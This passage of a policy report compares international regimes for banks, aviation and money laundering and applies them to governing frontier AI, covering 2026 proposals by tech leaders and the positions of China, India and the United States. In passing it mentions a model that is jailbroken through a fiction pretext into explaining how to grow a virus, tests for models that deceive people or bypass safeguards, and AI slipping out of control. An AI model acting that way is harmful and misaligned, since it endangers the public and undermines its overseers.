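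The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so the floor did not bind any bank until governments acted. The European Union passed a law to adopt it in 2024, and supervisors began to phase it in in January 2025. They can now punish EU banks that break it. Countries may also set stricter rules than the Committee agreed. China sets the basic minimum at 5% and India at 5.5%, above the agreed 4.5%.

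Members were supposed to apply the 2017 rules from January 2022, but the Committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. American regulators did not publish a draft until July 2023. The draft would have raised the capital requirements of the biggest American banks by about 19%, and the banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, said he would propose a 9% increase instead. The rules were still not in force in the United States at the start of 2026.

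Other members slowed down too. The United Kingdom postponed its version until January 2027 to wait for more clarity about American plans. The EU applied most of the package but twice delayed the part on trading risks to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage. In the example above, a bank in a country that delays has an extra $500 million to lend or pay out. Governments apply the rules partly because they expect others to do the same, and a delay by the largest member weakens that expectation. But most members eventually put most of the package into law, although nobody could force them to.

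### How one country can shut out another's airlines

Airlines have a stronger reason to care whether their government follows the rules, because they can lose routes if it doesn't. ICAO, a UN agency, maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, from pilots' licences to runway lighting. Its Council of 36 countries adopts a new standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's members object.

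A country that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard has to notify ICAO of how its practice differs. The United States has reported many such differences. A government can therefore reject a particular rule and stay in the system, but it has to do so publicly, so that other governments can judge whether the difference makes its aircraft less safe.

ICAO also audits governments. Its auditors check whether a country has an aviation law, a regulator with enough money and trained inspectors, and a record of fixing the faults those inspectors find. The auditors do not certify airlines or aircraft. If they find a serious danger that the government has failed to correct, ICAO publishes a warning.

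The country where an airline wants to land has the power to ban it. Under ICAO's founding treaty, countries must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew if the issuing country meets the minimum standards, and may refuse them if it does not. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. In January 2014 it decided that India's did not. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. India hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored India's rating in April 2015.

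The FAA had assessed the Indian regulator, so the restrictions applied even to an Indian airline with an excellent safety record. That gave every Indian airline that wanted to serve the American market a reason to press its government to improve the regulator.

### How the grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations require governments, for example, to make banks identify their customers and to find out who really owns a company. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, mostly through regional bodies linked to FATF.

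In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries assess what a government's laws require and whether those laws work. A country might have a good law against money laundering but never convict anyone under it. The experts read the laws, then visit for two or three weeks to question police, prosecutors, regulators and banks. They grade the country on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of effectiveness. FATF members discuss the report before publishing it.

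A country with serious weaknesses gets about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF can put it on the grey list, officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and agree an action plan with its government. Two G20 members have recently been on the list, Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. Foreign banks often ask more questions about payments to and from grey-listed countries, which makes business slower and more expensive, and some investors stay away. This happens even though FATF does not tell other countries to stop dealing with them.

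The effect may be large. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021), two IMF economists, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other inflows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%.

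Listed countries often have other problems that would frighten investors anyway, such as political trouble or weak courts. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to decide which of many such factors to adjust for, but they may have missed some. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a more modest effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, which used data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, with little sign of damage to trade. Both studies suggest that a list with no legal penalty can still hurt a country. But the IMF study covers only poorer economies, so it does not show that listing would hurt the United States or China.

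### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies the aviation and money-laundering models to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its own developers to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification might require a country to adopt both policies, so that no member could profit by trading with countries the others had shut out.

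For example, the organisation would first agree a rule against releasing models that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the minimum quality of the tests for that ability. South Korea would then pass a matching law and give a regulator the power to enforce it on South Korean companies. Auditors from the organisation would visit Seoul to read the law, check the regulator's budget and staff, and examine how it had handled past cases. If they were satisfied, South Korea would get its certificate.

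The company then trains a model. The Korean regulator tests it and finds that it will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if the user pretends to be writing a novel. The company fixes the fault, the regulator repeats the tests, and the model passes. The international auditors do not need to see the model. When a German hospital wants to buy software built on it, German officials only have to confirm that South Korea has a certificate.

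Now suppose a new government in Seoul wants its companies to catch up with the Americans and tells the regulator to approve everything. At the next audit, the organisation finds out and withdraws the certificate. Germany has to stop importing the model and other Korean goods that depend on Korean AI, which might include cars and phones. Chip suppliers abroad might stop deliveries. Korean manufacturers that had never worked on frontier AI would lose sales and have good reason to complain to their government, as Indian airlines did in 2014.

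The approach protects secrets better than an inspecting agency would, since only the home regulator handles the model. It also leaves out military AI, which governments would be most reluctant to discuss. But it would be hard to enforce at the border. An airport can turn away a plane from a banned airline, but customs officers cannot tell from a car which AI system helped to design it. People can also download an open-weight model from anywhere, and a company can offer AI over the internet without shipping anything.

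An import ban also would not stop a virus that someone abroad had designed with the model, so the threat of lost sales must be strong enough to persuade the government concerned to regulate properly in the first place.

Ho and colleagues list this kind of body as one of four that governments might want. A commission of experts would establish the scientific facts, much as the UN's scientific panel now does. A governance organisation would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership between governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for vaccines. A joint research project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would work on AI safety.

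The governance organisation could monitor countries more or less closely. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments report on themselves. ICAO and FATF go further by checking whether governments have adopted good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. An agency like the IAEA would be stricter and might look for large data centres and inspect them. Ho and colleagues expect countries to find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring, which is a good reason to begin with something like ICAO or FATF. They also suggest that countries could earn access to AI models or computing power by joining, which would give those with few AI products to export another reason to do so.

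### What Hassabis, Gates, Amodei and Altman asked for

In 2026 several prominent people in technology called for new rules or institutions, but not all of them wanted an international body.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. He proposed an American body, although Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presented it as a worldwide one. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The AI industry would probably provide most of the money, because he thinks the body would need excellent staff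 and a great deal of computing power.

This body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and count any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and attempts by the model to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

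Hassabis called this a starting point for shared international standards. He is proposing a national regulator with some features of an industry body, and it would reach foreign companies only because they want American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned whether access to those customers was enough to make foreign developers submit to an American body, and noted that China wanted an organisation open to all countries instead.

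In an August essay on AI, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for new national bodies and an international one that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer, according to GeekWire. Il Foglio reprinted the essay as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026). He wrote that countries with good national regulators would still face risks from across their borders, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. His examples combine inspection with market access. The Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty, restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, much as Trager and colleagues would restrict trade in AI.

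Gates told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free models, and should make sure that nobody can copy the model and remove the monitoring. He could not see the point of the voluntary testing that the US government introduced in 2026, because it had no clear threshold and no consequence for a model that crossed one. He also wanted to talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, about international rules for dangerous models, according to Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase*.

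In September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work on its premises, with access like an employee's, to check whether the company kept its safety promises and to report incidents. Amodei noted that bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. His own company, Anthropic, immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they let AI advance, with government help where the law made cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

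Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined national legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the speed of AI development and stop AI systems from completely taking over the work of improving themselves. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. His proposals combine industry standards, national law and diplomacy, and none of his three steps depends on a new intergovernmental organisation.

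Sam Altman has supported international, national and company-level proposals. In May, OpenAI backed a US-led international body that would include China. In July, he called Hassabis's plan for a national body a "thoughtful proposal", as Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reported. After Amodei's September essay, he agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Of these proposals, Altman could deliver only the evaluators himself. The positions are compatible, since an international board would need national regulators to carry out its rules and evaluators to supply them with facts.

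### Would the companies write their own rules?

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Frontier companies have most of the experts, computing power and models, so any board would depend on them for information, and many of its staff might hope to work for them later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. A limit on the speed of development could protect the leading company's position even if the company proposed it sincerely.

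Aviation shows how serious regulatory capture can be. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed the FAA's weak oversight as well as Boeing. Bank regulators made a similar choice when they let banks calculate risk with their own models, and they spent years negotiating the floor that now limits how far those models can lower a bank's capital requirements.

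Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* treats this exemption as an answer to the charge of regulatory capture. It addresses the complaint that big companies use regulation to hold back small ones, but the big companies could still write lenient rules for themselves. His plan for secret tests that developers cannot prepare for would protect better against this. However, he would still develop the first tests in consultation with the companies, because the body would not yet have the skill to write its own.

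Industry funding is less of a problem if companies must pay. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority gets its budget from compulsory fees on the firms it regulates, so a firm that dislikes a decision cannot withhold its share. An international board of government officials would also be more independent of the companies than an American body modelled on FINRA. Companies could still capture the board through its members, just as American banks got their own regulators to retreat from the Basel rules. Governments would need to pay for independent testers, such as AISI, who could tell them when a company's claims were wrong.

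### Could the rules keep up?

ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a standard, and the Basel capital floor took seven years to get from agreement to its first use in the EU. The UN's scientific panel found that the tasks AI agents can handle double in length every four to seven months. At that rate, they would double three to six times while a board on ICAO's timetable agreed a single rule, and at least 12 times on the Basel timetable. A test written at the start would probably be far too easy by the end.

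Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to revise its tests about every three months at first. An international board could do something similar by splitting its rules into two layers. Governments would agree on the slow-changing rules, such as the duty to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and to delay its release if it fails. Technical staff could update the questions and pass marks without a new negotiation. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend much the same approach, emphasising lasting requirements for how an organisation governs itself and technical criteria that change with the technology. Ho and colleagues suggest partnerships with faster expert groups.

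Some politics would remain after delegation. A higher pass mark could keep a company's new model off the market, so that company's government would want a say in the supposedly technical decision. The board would also have to keep deciding which models to cover. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the most advanced models of the previous year were already outdated and widely available. Regulating only the newest models could leave out older ones with dangerous abilities, but if the board kept regulating the older ones, it would soon be regulating software that millions of people already had on their own computers.

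### Poorer countries and the strongest one

Most countries have no vote on the rules set by three of the four bodies, and poorer countries often struggle to meet FATF's. In February 2025, 14 of the 25 countries on FATF's grey list were African. An AI board could create similar problems. A country might need a certificate to import chips, and would then have to set up a regulator even if it had no frontier developers to regulate. If the board excluded Chinese open-weight models, poorer countries could also lose access to the cheapest AI available to them.

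The burden need not be so heavy. A country without frontier developers could get its certificate by adopting the trade rules alone, and build a regulator only if a developer appeared. ICAO gives every member a vote in its assembly and helps countries fix the faults its auditors find. The board could also recognise laws that reach the same result by different means. The OECD's anti-bribery convention does this and calls it "functional equivalence", as a former OECD official explained in IPS Journal.

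She also identified a practical problem that affects rich countries too. The Basel Committee works because its members send officials with roughly the same job and powers. Few countries have a ministry for AI, she wrote, and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies. At a first meeting of an AI board, one country might send a scientist from a testing institute, another a trade official and a third a diplomat, and perhaps none would have the authority to carry out what they agreed. Countries would have to set up national regulators before the board, or at least at the same time.

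All these bodies have trouble with the United States, their most powerful member. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave it the lowest grade for its rules on revealing who owns a company, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The IPS Journal article gives another example, the 15% global minimum tax on company profits agreed at the OECD in 2021. Trump withdrew American support when he returned to office in January 2025. Five months later, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the minimum tax.

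She recommends a reform that would help a little. Members of the bribery convention approve a report on a country by "consensus minus one", so the country cannot veto criticism of itself. The same rule would let an AI board report truthfully on American or Chinese regulation, but it would not make other countries willing to lose access to American AI.

Aviation offers a more encouraging precedent. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had declared it safe. A large market thus shut out a product that the strongest country had approved, and it did so without ICAO's permission. But China's airlines could fly other planes. If Europe banned the leading American models, its companies would have to use Chinese models or less capable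 European ones, while their American competitors kept the best. A threat to exclude American AI will be more believable if good alternatives exist.

If the United States stayed out, certifying countries would also shut American companies out of foreign markets, including careful ones that wanted to follow the rules. The EU faced this problem after it banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007, and two years later it let the national carrier, Garuda, return while most of the others remained banned. An AI board could allow the same exception, letting an American developer submit its models to British or European testers and keep its customers abroad. The testers would then have to examine the models themselves, work that certifying countries was meant to spare them.

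## What China and India want from a global body

China and India belong to all four bodies that write rules for banks, airlines and payments, but neither government's AI plans include a power to shut countries out of foreign markets. China wants an organisation that is open to every state, spreads AI and leaves each government in charge of its own companies. India wants to help write any rules, ban some harmful uses and get cheaper access to the technology. Both claim to speak for the Global South, the poorer and emerging countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they compete to lead it.

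### Equal rights and sovereignty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which sets out China's principles, in October 2023. Under it, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and no country should form an exclusive group or use a technological monopoly to hold others back.

In July 2025 the government turned these principles into a 13-point plan, whose full text appears in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan treats AI as an "international public good" and lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. It calls for more data centres and computing power, especially in the Global South, and for open-source software. Countries would agree on technical standards through existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication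 Union. They would also test AI systems, grade them by risk and share information about threats. The UN would be the main channel for cooperation.

China's stress on sovereignty limits what a global body could do. Under China's principles, governments could agree, for example, that a model able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon was too dangerous to release, and they could settle on a test for it. A Chinese regulator would then test Chinese models and decide what to do about the results. It would be hard to reconcile those principles with foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre, or with other countries withholding chips because they distrusted the regulator. China's position is therefore compatible with a standards board, but not with the penalties that Trager and colleagues would attach to one.

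The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that China and Russia helped to found, similarly want to coordinate AI rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

China repeated its call for a UN-led framework on 15 September 2026, after several American researchers had warned that AI might kill everyone. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology* (2026). He added that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". The framework he described would rest on broad consensus, so it would be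 hard to impose a rule on China without its agreement.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also begun to build its own body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026), another eight signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 reported for the state news agency in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

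The organisation is not yet fully running. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and China was the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). When Guo announced China's ratification, he still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running.

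The founders include Russia and Brazil, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Indonesia also signed, and News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) adds South Africa. The members therefore include at least five of the G20's 19 member countries, counting China, and at least six of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that India chaired in 2026. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none of the original 29 signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

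China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote AI cooperation and governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its main jobs are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Клерк.ру also mentions joint research, training, and help with using AI in industry and medicine. Neither account includes testing frontier models before release or punishing companies among the organisation's jobs.

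Some of the help China offers is modest. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to Sixth Tone. That is 1,000 a year, or ten per country if 100 countries share them equally. Shared computing power and free models could matter more, since a government can use them without sending anyone to China.

### Strict rules at home

China's government insists on sovereignty abroad but regulates its own AI companies at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can order a company to correct a fault or suspend the service.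 Although China already has this powerful regulator, it joined the consensus on the Carolina Principles, which advise against new AI regulators.

The technical standard for these assessments requires a company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The company must try at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions, a limit meant to stop companies from passing by making the model refuse everything.

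Chinese regulators therefore already have experience setting tests with pass marks. But the 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, such as political incitement, discrimination or false information. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous system still inside a laboratory. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 discusses help with weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance. A global rule on frontier AI would require Chinese regulators to test earlier and for new dangers.

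Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China, human control of AI means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. If so, the government could accept new safety tests more easily than foreign supervision of them, because an outside inspector would share a power that the party keeps for itself.

### What critics think Beijing is after

Some suspect that China wants to shape technical standards to suit its companies. If the Shanghai organisation adopted the label that Chinese law already requires for AI-generated images as a common standard, Chinese companies could comply at once, while their competitors would have to change their products to sell in member countries. A ministry that had bought software to read the labels would also have a reason to choose a compatible supplier next time.

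In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, an analyst says such ties could become a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Jiji Press' *China Seeks to Expand Economic Influence through APEC Using AI* also predicts that China will use AI to draw poorer countries into its economic bloc.

Critics also suspect that China invokes equal rights in order to win relief from American limits on chip exports. Xi announced his 2023 initiative a day after Washington tightened those limits. In July 2026 he warned against stretching the idea of national security in AI, which The Business Times read as a rebuke to American policy. If most countries accepted an equal right to develop AI, Washington would find it harder to defend the limits. However, relief may be worth less to China than it once was. Graylin and Triolo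 (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the shortage of computing power was real but that Chinese companies were adapting to it.

Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Eco-Business that China's concern about the digital divide was genuine. He thought it far-fetched to treat technical help as a way of imposing Chinese values. The United States also wants foreign customers, and has its own programme to promote AI exports. An offer that serves China's interests can also benefit other governments. A health ministry with a free model and engineers who can run it is better off than one with neither, even if it later buys more from China. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, said the Shanghai organisation could become a leading institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*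 (2026).

China's handling of its own best models is a better test of its promises. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. Safety could be a good reason to stop the downloads, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. But Beijing would be withholding technology from other countries on security grounds, which is what it accuses Washington of doing.

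### Modi's compact and the New Delhi declaration

India's official proposals focus more on how people should use AI than on which organisation should govern it. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI. He wanted human oversight, transparency and "safety by design", meaning protections built in from the start. He also wanted strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025).

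Governments could enforce the compact's bans against people who misuse AI in their own countries, even if those countries had no frontier companies. Safety by design would apply to developers, and those building the most capable models are outside India. Modi's principles would need a compliance test and a regulator to change what those companies do. Business Standard recommended common safety standards and coordinated independent audits of high-risk systems, which would partly meet that need.

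India has not done this at home. The government published guidelines on AI governance in the same month as Modi's speech, but they rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI act. One of their principles is to put innovation before restraint. An Indian delegation to a standards board would therefore have no AI regulator with legal powers behind it, which is the problem the former OECD official identified.

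The New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 shows India's priorities more clearly. Its seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, skills, science, energy-efficient systems, and secure and trusted AI. India and its partners also produced a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning that more countries should get access to the basic resources and adapt them to local needs. For safety, the declaration pointed to a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which a regulator could use but companies are not required to.

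India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said at the UN in September 2026 that AI must not create new divides. He urged countries of the Global South to use their existing forums to make sure that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reported, and offered to share tools and frameworks developed in the Global South. But he complained that some international organisations had "become a problem for us to solve".

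### Why India distrusts bodies designed without it

The figures cited most often for the representation argument come from UN advisers, who looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and more than 100, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Those seven countries were the members of the G7, so neither China nor India was among them. Guterres said at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua.

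One argument for wider membership is fairness. If a model can help someone start a pandemic, people in every country are at risk, including those with no say over its release. There is also a practical argument, since rule-makers in California or Brussels may not think to test whether a model's safeguards work in Hindi or Swahili, although millions of people use it in those languages. But wider membership makes agreement harder, and joining does not give a government the expertise to contribute. India has already taken part in many of the international talks on AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but neither gave it any power over a frontier company.

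India's experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps explain why it cares who writes the rules. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. China had qualified with its first test in 1964. The treaty requires the five to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

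In 1965 India and seven other non-aligned countries in the disarmament talks asked for a balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. In India's view, the final treaty instead divided the world into two permanent classes. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called this "nuclear apartheid".

After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control trade in nuclear technology. Because India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had trouble buying reactors and fuel for decades. The group made an exception for India in 2008, and in return India agreed to put 14 of its reactors under international safeguards while keeping its weapons programme outside them. So India does not object to inspectors as such, since it accepted them when it gained access to nuclear trade and did not have to accept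 a lower status.

An AI agreement could similarly divide countries into two classes. If governments banned the training of larger models in 2027, American and Chinese companies might keep the ones they had already trained, while an Indian company could never build its first. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would add to the grievance by giving the United States and China the only permanent say over when to relax the limits. India has already faced unequal treatment over chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped how many advanced AI chips India could buy while exempting 18 close allies, though the Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

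India's refusal to join would damage an AI agreement less today than it damaged the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India built a bomb outside that treaty, but it has no frontier AI model that other countries need to restrain. That could change, and a government that expects its companies to catch up has good reason to object before the rules become permanent.

### A private plan for an institute in India

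China and India both belong to BRICS, whose leaders said at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro that the UN should be at the core of AI governance and that developing countries needed help to build their own capacity. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, with AI governance on the agenda.

Before that meeting, two Indians outside government proposed a new body, the International Institute for Regulatory Development. They are Sunil Mehta, a banker who chairs the Asia Society India Centre, and Richa Roy, a lawyer. In *BRICS Summit is a moment for India to push for a global*, they complained that Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates had called for international coordination without planning a place in it for fast-growing emerging markets. They had first suggested the institute in 2023, when India chaired the G20.

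The institute would cover AI, finance and climate risk. Its permanent staff would do research, help train regulators and give early warning of dangers, using data from emerging markets as well as rich countries. They might study how a fall in the price of American AI companies would spread to Indian banks. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has warned that debt, high share prices and optimism about AI could together worsen a market fall across borders.

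The staff would also keep a record of what regulators had tried and what had worked. Mehta and Roy are encouraged by Project Dunbar, a digital-currency platform that four central banks, including those of Singapore and South Africa, built together. India could contribute the results of AI trials in its payment system, UPI.

The third function is to develop standards that suit countries at different stages of development and contribute them to the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee and any future body for frontier AI. A small lender in Kenya, for example, would not have to do the same paperwork as a global bank. The institute would not test frontier models itself, but Mehta and Roy think it could help prepare for a body that would.

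Under the proposal, India would house the institute, and BRICS would help start it without owning it. Governments, companies and international lenders, including the New Development Bank founded by BRICS countries, would share the cost. G20 and OECD members, development banks and the Financial Stability Board could join. A working group chaired by India would present a charter to the 2027 BRICS summit and to the G20's finance officials, who will be meeting under the British presidency that year.

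The open membership is the plan's best feature, because it would let Western countries take part without joining a BRICS organisation. The voting rules could cause trouble, because Mehta and Roy want governance weighted to reflect where growth and users are. India has more ChatGPT users than any country except the United States, so a count of users would favour it. Togo or Laos would gain very little, and might see the institute as another club with two classes of member. The institute would also need protection from the influence of company donors, like that which compulsory fees give British financial regulators, since it would be helping to write rules for some of those donors.

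### Where the two governments agree and where they part

China and India both want a global body to include poorer countries and to treat economic development as part of its job. They also want wider access to computing power. China offers to help other countries build data centres, while India subsidises the use of more than 38,000 AI chips for its own researchers and start-ups. Both governments would be reluctant to support a body that only imposed restrictions. A developing country that got chips or training from the body would have more reason to accept its rules.

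China and India disagree much more about who should lead it. China founded and hosts the Shanghai organisation, which India has not joined. Pakistan, India's main rival, is a founding member. India and China have also long disputed their Himalayan border, where fighting in 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India then banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps and tightened its checks on Chinese investment. Relations have improved since the two governments agreed on border patrols in October 2024, but India still has reason to be wary of relying on Chinese technology.

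Even so, India wants access to Chinese models. In January 2025 its technology minister said the country would run DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, so Indian users' data would not have to go to China. India can use openly released Chinese models this way without joining a Chinese organisation, but it would lose that option if Beijing restricted downloads.

India's closest ties in advanced technology are with the United States. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced tens of billions of dollars of investment in India, much of it in data centres. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs. According to UA.News, the South China Morning Post regards Pax Silica as a rival to the Shanghai organisation. India therefore has more to lose than China from a global body that Washington opposes.

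China and India have both supported giving the UN the central role, but they also differ in their status within it. Each has one vote in the General Assembly. China also has a veto in the Security Council, where India has sought a permanent seat for decades.

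## The case against a new body: the United States position

The United States government opposes any new international regulator for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", as Common Dreams reported. Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said Washington would ask them not to build new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to* (2026).

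This position suits American companies. Rozen and Whittington, who covered the meeting for Reuters, noted that the biggest AI companies want fewer rules, or a role in writing them, because government requirements could delay new models and reduce profits. Several of the arguments for the position are good despite this self-interest.

### Regulators who already know the harms

AI can do harm in different ways. Hospital software might miss a tumour, a bank's program might refuse loans to people because of their race, and a self-driving car might fail to detect a cyclist. The United States already has regulators for medical devices, banks and cars. Their staff know what goes wrong in each industry, and they have the legal power to demand records and punish companies. A new AI regulator would have to learn about all three industries, and companies would answer to two regulators that might disagree.

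David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told the G20 ministers that existing American laws already covered fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products, copyright and non-consensual imagery, according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026). On this view, if those laws leave a gap, a government can fill it without building a new agency around the technology. Kratsios told the same meeting that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

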